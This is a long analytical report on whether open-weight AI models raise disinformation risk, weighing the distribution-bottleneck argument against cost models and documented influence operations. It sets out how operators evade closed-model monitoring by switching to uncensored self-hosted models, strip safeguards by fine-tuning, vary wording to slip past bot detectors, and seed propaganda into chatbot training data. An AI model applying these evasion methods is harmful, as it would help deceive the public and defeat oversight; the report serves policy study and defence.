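# Disinformation Risk from Open Foundation Models and the Distribution-Bottleneck Argument

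## The argument and the risk framework behind it

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as writing articles or producing images. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. An open foundation model, or open-weight model, is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, such as Meta's Llama 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through a service such as ChatGPT, where the developer can monitor their use and ban them.

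Since 2019, researchers and officials have argued about whether releasing models openly helps people who spread disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive. The main concern is influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions.

One reply, known as the distribution-bottleneck argument, is that spreading falsehoods is harder than writing them. An operation also needs accounts, an audience, amplification and a way to survive platform moderation. Distribution in this sense probably costs far more than content, so cheaper content changes little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) attached this argument to a general method for judging how much risk open release adds. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil society and industry, including Meta and Hugging Face,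 which release or host open models.

### What open release changes

Some distinctive features of open models are clearly useful, such as the option to run a model on one's own machine without sending private data to anyone. Three distinctive features matter to a propagandist. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until its safeguards stop working. The developer does not see what users do with the model, especially when they run it on their own hardware. Nobody can undo the release, because even if the developer withdraws the download, copies remain and users pass them on.

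Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. The safeguards on closed models also fail, and some developers let customers fine-tune these models, which can remove the protections much as it does in open models.

The dispute took shape around two releases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The company was most worried about large-scale disinformation, so it published the models in stages, from smallest to largest, finishing in November. It found no evidence of misuse during that time. In early 2023 Meta restricted access to LLaMA instead, giving the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Someone leaked the weights about a week later, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the danger of misuse.

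Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton responded to the alarm over LLaMA's leak within days in a blog post, *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). They credited the philosopher Seth Lazar with the core idea, that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. They noted that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been free to download for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They proposed that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared for some months after the leak.

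That works only if somebody would notice the misuse. Matt Salganik, a colleague, raised this point, and the two authors replied that software recognises machine-written text fairly well in bulk, even if it errs on single items. This looks optimistic. Three months later, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), reported that OpenAI's own detector missed about three-quarters of AI-written text.

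### The argument in premises

The essay also holds the fullest version of the argument. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Generative AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to create, and it may help operators sound more at home in a foreign culture.
2. Bad actors could already make convincing fakes. Photoshop has long been enough, an old photograph of some other event may do, and a hoaxer can always pay a digital artist for ten minutes' work.
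3. An operation succeeds only if its content reaches people, and getting content into their social media feeds costs far more than creating it.
4. Generative AI does nothing to lower the cost of distribution.

The conclusion of the distribution-bottleneck argument is that generative AI is unlikely to make disinformation radically more effective, and that defenders should concentrate on distribution instead of trying to stop people from generating fakes.

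Kapoor and Narayanan add that studies of Russian social media accounts in the 2016 US election detected no meaningful effect on attitudes, polarization or voting. If the accounts had no such effect, the stakes are lower than most people think, but this point is separate from the distribution argument and would hold even if distribution were not a bottleneck.

The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which rest on simple arithmetic. If an operation spends *p* on production and *d* on distribution, free content cuts its budget by a fraction *p*/(*p* + *d*). For example, if distribution costs nine times as much as production, the saving is a tenth. But the essay does not estimate either cost. Its main evidence is a single case, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread through verified Twitter accounts.

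The cost calculation also leaves out quality. If AI made each message more persuasive, or let one operator hold thousands of tailored conversations at once, the operation might gain far more than the money it saved. A reader raised roughly this objection in a comment on *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their essay, where they had written that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They had already conceded much of the point in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, where they called personalised conversation, rather than cheaper messages, probably the biggest threat from language models for both disinformation and fraud. The argument is therefore a decent response to concerns about the volume of disinformation, but a much weaker one to concerns that AI will make it more persuasive.

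### Six steps, and one study scored

The 2024 paper centres on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or technology that already existed. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for establishing this risk for any kind of misuse, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it on every step. For disinformation they chose *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* by Musser (2023), which models what propagandists pay for content.

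| Step, and what an analyst must do | Score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification: name the misuse, the actors and their method | Complete | Musser describes the threat clearly: propagandists can cheaply create content for influence operations |
| Existing risk: establish how bad things are without open models | Partial | He gives Chinese and Russian examples of mass posting, but counts posts and does not analyse their effect on society or on opinion |
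| Existing defences: establish what already holds the threat back | Absent | He mentions the efforts of platforms and model developers without analysing whether they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add | Absent | He shows that content gets cheaper, but not whether anyone wants more of it, whether it works, whether open models get past existing defences, or what distribution costs |
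| Ease of defence: ask how defenders could adapt | Partial | He analyses the cost of evading monitoring on closed models, but not what platforms could do, such as moderating by behaviour or improving their tests for bots |
| Uncertainty and assumptions: state them | Complete | He sets out his assumptions about the actors, the relative costs of open and closed models, and the cost of evading monitoring |

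Six of the seven studies received incomplete scores. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete score does not make a study flawed; it means that the study, taken alone, does not show that open models increase the risk. Musser set out to model the cost of content, so his low marks partly reflect questions he did not ask.

The authors make the bottleneck argument when explaining one of these marks, the "absent" for evidence of marginal risk. They write that Musser leaves out distribution costs, such as maintaining user profiles and avoiding moderation, which are "likely to overshadow the cost of content creation". They say almost nothing more about the argument, and they neither measure the two costs nor cite anyone who has. They apply the six steps to two other threats, in what they call preliminary analyses, but not to disinformation. They judge the marginal risk of open models to be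 low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and considerable for digitally altered intimate images of people who did not consent.

The paper found that nobody had yet shown how much disinformation risk open models add, so it would be wrong to cite it as finding that they add little. Under the same scoring method, the evidence for the claim about distribution costs would also be rated "absent".

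Kapoor and colleagues would have governments consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a marginal risk large enough to worry about. Until then, the lack of evidence favours release. Someone more concerned that release is irreversible could instead put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, and the framework's six steps do not settle that disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

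### Worse than what?

The definition of marginal risk allows two different comparisons. Open models can be compared with hired writers, Photoshop and web search to find out whether AI makes disinformation worse, or with ChatGPT and other services that monitor their users to find out whether open models make it worse than closed models already do. Only the second comparison bears directly on whether a developer should publish weights.

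Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 essay is about generative AI in general, and its premises do not mention open weights. A reader could accept all of those premises and still think an open model is more useful to a propagandist than a closed one.

The distribution-bottleneck argument partly applies to open models, because if production is a small share of an operation's budget, the extra saving from using an open model is an even smaller share. But a closed-model developer's monitoring, besides making content more expensive, also gives someone a chance to detect the operation while it is under way, cut it off, and warn others. A propagandist who runs an open model locally removes that chance, whatever the price of distribution. The value of that chance depends on how often monitoring catches anyone, which the argument's premises don't address. Musser separately examined how much language models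 save compared with human authors and what monitoring controls on closed models achieve.

### The NTIA's test

An executive order of October 2023 called for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024. The NTIA adopted Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk and made it stricter. In the report's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from non-AI technology or from smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released.

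For disinformation, the NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* chapter reports "mixed" assessments of whether open models, at the capabilities of the time, pose risks distinct from those of closed ones. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) forecast that generative models would improve content, cut its cost and increase the scale of campaigns. The agency set this forecast against the bottleneck argument. It saw the open question as whether volume alone could overwhelm the platforms' gatekeepers, and noted that some researchers doubted this. Its footnotes for the bottleneck argument and the doubt cite the 2023 essay and the 2024 paper. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote both, so the two citations should not count as independent judgements.

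The chapter is less consistent on political deepfakes. It begins with the claim that open models have introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, but ends with doubt that current ones add much, since people can also make deepfakes with closed tools. (A closed voice-cloning model produced the fake Biden robocall of January 2024.) The second position fits the agency's own test better. Overall, the NTIA (2024) advised monitoring for risks and not restricting the weights of currently available systems.

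### A baseline that moves

Because the NTIA compares new open models with weights already released, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model raises some risk by 3 per cent over its predecessor, and reviewers object only to jumps of more than 5 per cent, they will never object, even though the risk will have grown by 34 per cent after ten releases.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research group GovAI, call this the "boiling frog" effect. They criticize the safety policies of AI companies, at least six of which refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same criticism, that each model can look safe next to the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk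 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to open weights in particular, and rejects comparison with the previous open release as "a slippery slope". These critics are concerned with graver harms than propaganda, but their reasoning applies to propaganda too because it does not depend on the type of harm.

Several sources together offer a good reply. Williams and colleagues themselves regard marginal risk as a sensible approach in general, and easier to measure than absolute risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that moving baselines invite "risk creep" but points out that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The strongest argument comes from the NTIA, which notes that nobody can recall weights once they are released, so restrictions do the most good on models that haven't been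 released yet. If equally capable weights are already on thousands of hard drives, withholding one more set prevents very little. The agency added that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

The reply works for the narrow question of whether to withhold this particular model, but not for how much risk open models have added in total, which has to be measured against a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow a fixed baseline, since they accept comparisons with baselines other than the status quo, even hypothetical ones. But they don't require one, and their closed-model baseline shifts whenever closed models improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which favours marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, asks for what is missing here, a clear statement of which baseline the analyst is using. For disinformation, a natural fixed baseline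 is a propagandist in 2018, before GPT-2, working with paid writers and old photographs.

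## What AI saves in producing content, and what open weights add

Musser's cost model also starts with paid writers. He published it in August 2023, so its prices are out of date, but its formulas still show which costs matter most. They cover short social media posts and leave out the cost of distribution, an omission that Kapoor and colleagues criticised.

### The price of a post

If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*. Musser took wages and output from press reports on Russian troll farms, chiefly the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Reported wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. He sampled at random from those ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 a post.

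Now suppose that a language model drafts each post, and a worker either approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. The worker gets through drafts *α* times as fast as he could write posts, so his time costs *w*/(*αL*) per draft. Running the model adds an inference cost, *IC*. Only a share *p* of the drafts are usable (*p* no longer stands for production spending, as it did earlier), so the operator has to pay for 1/*p* drafts to get one post:

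cost per post = (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

| Input | Meaning | Musser's range | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $4 |
| *L* | posts written by hand per hour | 5 to 25 | 10 |
| *α* | speed-up from reviewing instead of writing | 2 to 10 | 5 |
| *IC* | computing cost per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | $0.01 |
| *p* | usable share of drafts | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.75 |

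With the example's values, a handwritten post costs $4/10 = $0.40. Reviewing one draft costs $4/50 = $0.08, and computing adds $0.01, for a total of $0.09. Dividing that by 0.75 gives $0.12 a post. The cost of ten million posts therefore falls from $4.0 million to $1.2 million, a saving of 70 per cent.

Drafting with AI is cheaper than having people write whenever *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, is greater than 1/*α* + *IC*·*L*/*w*, where *α* is how many times faster a worker reviews a draft than writes one. The last term is tiny because computing costs so little compared with labour. If a worker reviews five times as fast as he writes, the model saves money once slightly more than one draft in five is usable. Across his whole range of inputs, Musser found an average break-even of about 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.12 to 0.51, so a model could be worth using even if most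 of its drafts were unusable.

Musser put the possible saving at up to 70 per cent for a highly reliable model. If three-quarters of drafts are usable, ten million posts cost $3 million less on average, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from wages and output, for which he had only a handful of Russian reports. The values for *α* come from studies of programmers using code-completion tools, and nobody knows how well they apply to propaganda. Ten million posts is a realistic number. Musser estimates from Twitter's disclosures, covering parts of 2018 to 2021, that Serbia's state-linked accounts posted about 17 million tweets, as did Saudi Arabia's, and that Russia's posted about 5 million.

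### What monitoring can cost a propagandist

In Musser's model, each draft from a closed model carries a chance *λ* that the developer detects the operator and closes the account. Each detection costs the operator *P*, the cost of opening a new account and getting back to work. He assumed this takes a worker half an hour to two hours. In the example, *P* is $5. Monitoring adds *Pλ* to the cost of every draft, usable or not.

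If no open model exists, the operator's only alternative is to go back to having people write the content. That becomes worthwhile when (0.09 + 5*λ*)/0.75 reaches $0.40, which happens when the chance of detection, *λ*, is 4.2 per cent. At that point, monitoring eliminates the entire $2.8 million saving. Musser's average for this threshold was about 4 per cent.

Suppose there is also an open model that is 90 per cent as good as the closed one, so that 67.5 per cent of its drafts are usable. Nobody monitors it, and each usable post costs $0.09/0.675, or about $0.133. The operator now switches to it once the chance of detection on the closed model passes 0.2 per cent, and pays $1.33 million for ten million posts instead of $1.2 million. Better monitoring of the closed model can therefore add at most about $133,000 to this operator's costs.

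| Detection chance per draft | Cheapest way to make ten million posts, no open model | The same, with an open model 90% as good | Saving due to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.21m | $1.21m | none |
| 0.1% | $1.27m | $1.27m | none |
| 0.2% | $1.33m | $1.33m | none |
| 1% | $1.87m | $1.33m | $0.53m |
| 2% | $2.53m | $1.33m | $1.20m |
| 4.2% or more | $4.00m (by hand) | $1.33m | $2.67m |

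Open weights save a propagandist the cost that monitoring of a closed model would impose, minus the extra cost of using a weaker model. If closed-model developers catch fewer than one draft in a thousand, open weights change little, because monitoring adds almost nothing to the propagandist's costs. Open release can therefore greatly help propagandists only if monitoring of closed models works well, or would work well without open models to undercut it. Musser had no data on real detection rates and left *λ* as a free parameter.

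(Readers who go to the original will also find a figure of $740,000 for the most that monitoring can cost when the open model is about 93 per cent as good. This looks like an error. His own formula gives just under $100,000 at his average inputs.)

The $5 penalty is hard to believe. At a detection chance of 4.2 per cent, the operator in the example would face 560,000 bans, each only a nuisance. Real bans are surely rarer and can do much more damage, since a developer that finds an operation may expose it. The formula depends only on the product *Pλ*, so it can be recalculated for fewer, more expensive detections. If each detection costs $50,000 in burned accounts and websites, 56 detections over the whole campaign cancel the saving, and an operator with access to an open model should switch to it once it expects about three. On these assumptions, even occasional detection is a serious deterrent,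 and access to an open model is worth more than the $5 penalty suggests.

Open models also have set-up costs. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 fine-tuning an open model to match a closed one that carries a 0.1 per cent chance of detection. The open model becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 posts. Small operations would spend less by staying with the closed service and accepting the bans.

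A state could also train its own model. Musser assumed a training cost of $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, and found that this would save money only if the state produced more than roughly 310 million posts, even if the only alternative were OpenAI's monitored models. Open release therefore gives propagandists a model that few of them would have paid to build for this purpose.

In April 2023 a network of Twitter accounts was posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, evidently by accident. Musser took this as a hint that propagandists may choose whatever is easiest to use, even where an open model would be cheaper.

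### Which inputs have moved by 2026

Token prices, which AI companies charge for each small chunk of text, have fallen since 2023, but this has little effect on the total cost. In the example, the worker's time accounts for $0.08 of the $0.09 cost of each draft, so even free computing would only reduce the cost of ten million posts from $1.2 million to $1.07 million.

The quality of open models matters more. Open models are increasingly at the frontier of capability, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the open model in the example were 99 per cent as good as the closed one, monitoring could cost the operator at most about $12,000. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, which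 favours well-funded users. But writing short political posts doesn't require the largest models.

Human review is the cost that could fall the most. An operator who posted every draft unread would pay only for computing, about $100,000 for ten million posts, though a quarter of them would be of poor quality. Musser thought this could suit campaigns that aim to distract people, where the quality of any single post hardly matters, but he expected most operators to keep using human reviewers.

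In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) examined the Chinese companies that sell opinion monitoring and online commenting to the state. She found that, as of April 2026, most of their systems were still semi-autonomous, with human operators, and fully autonomous ones were largely in testing. She also found a benefit that Musser's wage figures don't capture, which is that language models ease Chinese firms' shortage of people who write foreign languages well. However, human review is only useful if someone at the firm can read the drafts.

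### Small models in a political argument

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether models small enough to run on consumer hardware could keep up a political persona. He used three open-weight models of 24 to 30 billion parameters and Gemini Nano, which Google ships with Chrome but does not release as open weights. Each model played eight personas, from an encouraging moderate to a sarcastic far-right commenter.

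Olejnik used 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each model answered every original post in every persona and, in a separate condition, answered the comment that had changed the poster's mind, for a total of 11,520 replies. Qwen3, one of the open models, graded all the replies for style, tone and political stance, with no human raters.

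None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The replies stayed in character, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. Replies to a counter-argument were also more extreme than replies to the original post. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share graded as extreme rose from between 42 and 64 per cent, depending on the model, to between 69 and 85 per cent.

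Qwen3 graded its own replies, which is an obvious weakness, but this doesn't seem to have raised its persona scores, which were the lowest of the four. A more serious limitation is that Olejnik did not measure persuasion. He concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach. That is a fair conclusion about production, but his scores show only that the replies fitted the personas, not that a propagandist would post them unread or that anyone would believe them.

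The absence of refusals is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because Olejnik did not run the same prompts through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, and a closed model might well take one side of a political argument too. On persuasion, he cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in several settings. If that result holds up outside experiments, a propagandist gives up little persuasiveness by choosing a small open model.

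### Operations that used open-weight models

The clearest case is CopyCop, a covert Russian network also known as Storm-1516. It set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), its operators very likely generate articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers instead of relying on Western AI services.

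The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained at a round table in January 2025 that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Articles on the sites also contained stray model output, including a training cutoff date that roughly fits Llama 3.

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for an AI server at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and for part of the rent on the apartment that housed it, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's December 2024 notice *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. The center built the server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked its work. The Treasury did not name the model, so the link to Llama rests on Recorded Future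 and earlier reporting by the Washington Post.

Running uncensored models locally has also hurt the network. Recorded Future's analysts think that removing the safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions, and the sites have published articles that end with the model's comments on its own rewriting. In Musser's terms, *p* has gone down and nobody is paying for careful review. Open weights may also have done more to protect the operation than to enlarge it. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop sites were already publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024, before analysts had evidence of self-hosted models.

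OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi that apparently went ahead after ChatGPT, a closed model, refused to help plan it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for that help in October 2025. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

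Other reports from this user described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff and locally run AI models, and claimed that teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but monitoring let OpenAI observe at length an operation that mostly ran elsewhere.

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state, is a weaker example than the press coverage implies. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, received 399 pages of leaked company documents, and it describes an army of fake personas powered by DeepSeek. GoLaxy denied the allegations. In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein explains that the documents mostly show older machine-learning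 methods, and that he and Benson extrapolated to generative AI from a DeepSeek partnership mentioned on the company's website. According to Ohlberg, the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of any sophisticated campaign.

It is also unclear how much either Chinese operation needed open weights. A Chinese developer could give the police or a state-linked contractor access to a model without publishing the weights, and would have little reason to ban them. CopyCop, by contrast, used Meta's model for work that American companies try to block, and could do so without interference only because Meta had published the weights.

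CopyCop mainly gained security. No developer could watch its prompts or close its account, and the uncensored models did not refuse its requests. Open weights also let an operator avoid labelling. Tse and colleagues point out that a closed service can attach watermarks or other marks of origin to whatever it generates, while anyone who holds the weights can remove such marks. That advantage is still mostly theoretical, since labels played no part in exposing any of these operations.

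Analysts identified CopyCop's models from its operators' mistakes and Dougan's public remarks, and OpenAI learned about the Chinese police's local models because somebody pasted internal reports into ChatGPT. A more careful operation would leave no such traces, so there are probably more cases than those known.

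## What distribution requires, and whether AI makes it cheaper

In May 2023 a Twitter account posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred together, and the Arlington County fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the accounts that spread it. The hoaxer's account had a blue check mark, which made it look like a real news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted the post.

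The hoax needed an account that looked trustworthy, an audience, some time before anyone debunked or removed the picture, and people with many followers to share it. Most posts also depend on the ranking software that determines what appears in each user's feed.

The case supports only half of the distribution-bottleneck argument. Distribution decided whether the hoax worked, but it doesn't seem to have cost much. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe access to verified accounts as cheap and easy, and the retweets may have been luck. Something can be a bottleneck because it is scarce or unpredictable, which a comparison of costs would not show.

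### What accounts, engagement and attention cost

Most platforms make new users enter a code sent to a phone number, and a grey market sells these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the codes' daily price in 197 countries. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers behind the index, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

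Some verification codes don't work. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that researchers trying to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one big provider and over 90 per cent with another. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. On both apps, a visible phone number reveals an account's country, so an operator needs local numbers. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

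Likes and comments are cheap too. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to test the platforms. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that €252 bought 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares in autumn 2025. (It also gives €252 as the total for a separate test with adverts, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) Fake engagement was already cheap before generative AI. In the centre's first test, in 2019, it paid €300 for 25,750 likes, 20,000 views, 5,100 followers and 3,530 comments.

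Getting the attention of real people costs more than buying likes from bots. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation.

| What the money buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
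| Phone verification for one fake account | $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $4.93 in Japan | University of Cambridge |
| The same for one WhatsApp account, global average | $1.02 | University of Cambridge |
| 156,000 fake views on X | €10 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| 206,234 views of adverts run from fake accounts | €130 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| 1,000 views of a YouTube advert that users can't skip | $2.70 to $8.10 on Google's figures; about $50 in the 2024 US campaign, according to practitioners | Chen and colleagues |
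| One chatbot conversation with a person recruited by advert | $3.68 | Chen and colleagues |

None of these prices covers being picked up by journalists or people with large followings, which is what made the Pentagon hoax work.

### The cost-share arithmetic

If content makes up a share *s* of an operation's total cost and AI cuts the cost of content by a fraction *g*, the total falls by *g* × *s*. Musser thought a highly reliable model could save at most 70 per cent of the cost of content (*g* = 0.7). That would cut the total by 7 per cent if content is a tenth of it and by 35 per cent if content is half.

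The distribution-bottleneck argument therefore depends on *s* being small and on distribution costing as much as before. If AI also cuts the cost of distribution by a fraction *h*, the total cost falls by *gs* + *h*(1 − *s*).

| Content's share of total cost before AI, *s* | Fall in total cost if distribution costs the same | If distribution gets 20% cheaper | If distribution gets 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
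| 0.1 | 7% | 25% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 45% | 60% |

The smaller the share of the cost that goes to content, the more the outcome depends on distribution. If distribution makes up 90 per cent of the cost, it matters a great deal whether AI makes it even slightly cheaper.

The value of *s* varies because an operator pays for a post once but pays for attention reader by reader. If an operator buys 1,000 views for the $0.40 handwritten post in the earlier example, content is 13 per cent of the cost at the lowest YouTube price and less than 1 per cent at the price campaigns paid in 2024. If the operator buys no views and posts from a 26-cent account that lasts for 100 posts, content is over 99 per cent of the cost, though perhaps nobody reads it. The claim that content is a small share of the cost therefore holds for a few items shown to many people, but not for many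 items that each reach almost nobody.

Conversations fall in between. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model accounted for 1.4 per cent of the cost of a conversation. That figure is weaker support for the argument than it looks, because it is the share after AI has already made the talking cheap. If a worker on $4 an hour had spent 15 minutes on each conversation instead, labour would have cost $1 out of $4.63, or 22 per cent, and switching to AI would have cut the total by about a fifth.

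### Does distribution stay as expensive?

Platforms often catch fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, for example by posting the same words. A language model can give each account its own wording. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that varying the wording, slang and posting times can get past older detectors. *Disinformation with LLMs*, an Interconnects newsletter essay, predicts serious trouble for platforms that moderate by content. But rewording posts does not hide the IP addresses, accounts and behaviour that, as the essay concedes, a lot of moderation examines.

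Distribution through the cheapest bots has so far become slightly more expensive. Five weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement from such bots, the platforms had removed 50.4 per cent of the accounts that delivered it, up from 13 per cent in the 2024 test. The removal rate was 82 per cent on X but only 4 per cent on TikTok. The price of fake accounts also rose on every platform.

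However, these were crude bots that sell likes. For the same report, the analysis firm Cyabra compared older fake accounts with newer ones and found that the newer ones use AI to write comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers. Such an account doesn't need followers, because people who read the original post can also see its comments. This probably makes distribution cheaper, but Cyabra did not measure by how much.

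Recommendation feeds are a bigger problem for the argument, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe it in their own essay. They write that on platforms such as TikTok only the content matters, "not who created it", and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. An operator with no followers could therefore post a thousand videos and hope that one spreads widely. In that case production is the main cost of reaching people, so *s* is close to 1, and making videos more cheaply lowers the cost of reaching people. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 pays for hundreds of AI-generated videos.

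This works less well when everybody can make a thousand videos, because people don't have more time to watch and each video has a smaller chance of taking off. Platforms can also limit it, since they control the ranking. Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues (2023), in *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation*, suggest ranking posts partly by signs of quality that are harder to fake than the content, such as whether a varied group of people reads a source. They also expect users to rely more on who posted something once they can't judge it by how it looks. That would make trusted accounts more valuable and distribution harder, although people can fake some of the same signs by buying likes and followers.

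AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, could reduce the labour of running accounts, since people do most of that work at a keyboard. Schroeder and colleagues describe "AI swarms", groups of agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in varied ways, adapt to reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. A single operator could run thousands of personas this way. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a much simpler system that wrote posts, made images and video, and published them on all seven platforms in their test without further human help.

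The premise that generative AI doesn't lower the cost therefore looks wrong for this part of distribution. It's less clear that account labour was the main limit on operations. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, as an example of the limits of human operators. But the figure could be explained at least as well by most people having no interest in those accounts, in which case they would have ignored more of them too.

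Schroeder and colleagues present much of the harm they describe as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. If such swarms arrive, open weights will probably matter more for running them than for writing articles, because thousands of personas talking all day would send a steady stream of requests to a hosted model, and its developer would have a good chance of noticing.

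### Chatbots as a channel

A propagandist can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already use. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people visit the sites, and many researchers think they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models and search engines. Dougan, of the CopyCop network, told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

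NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. It called the tactic a powerful new distribution channel.

A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent, including some of the same answers, cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed, and only 1 per cent used such a site to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that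 repeated it.

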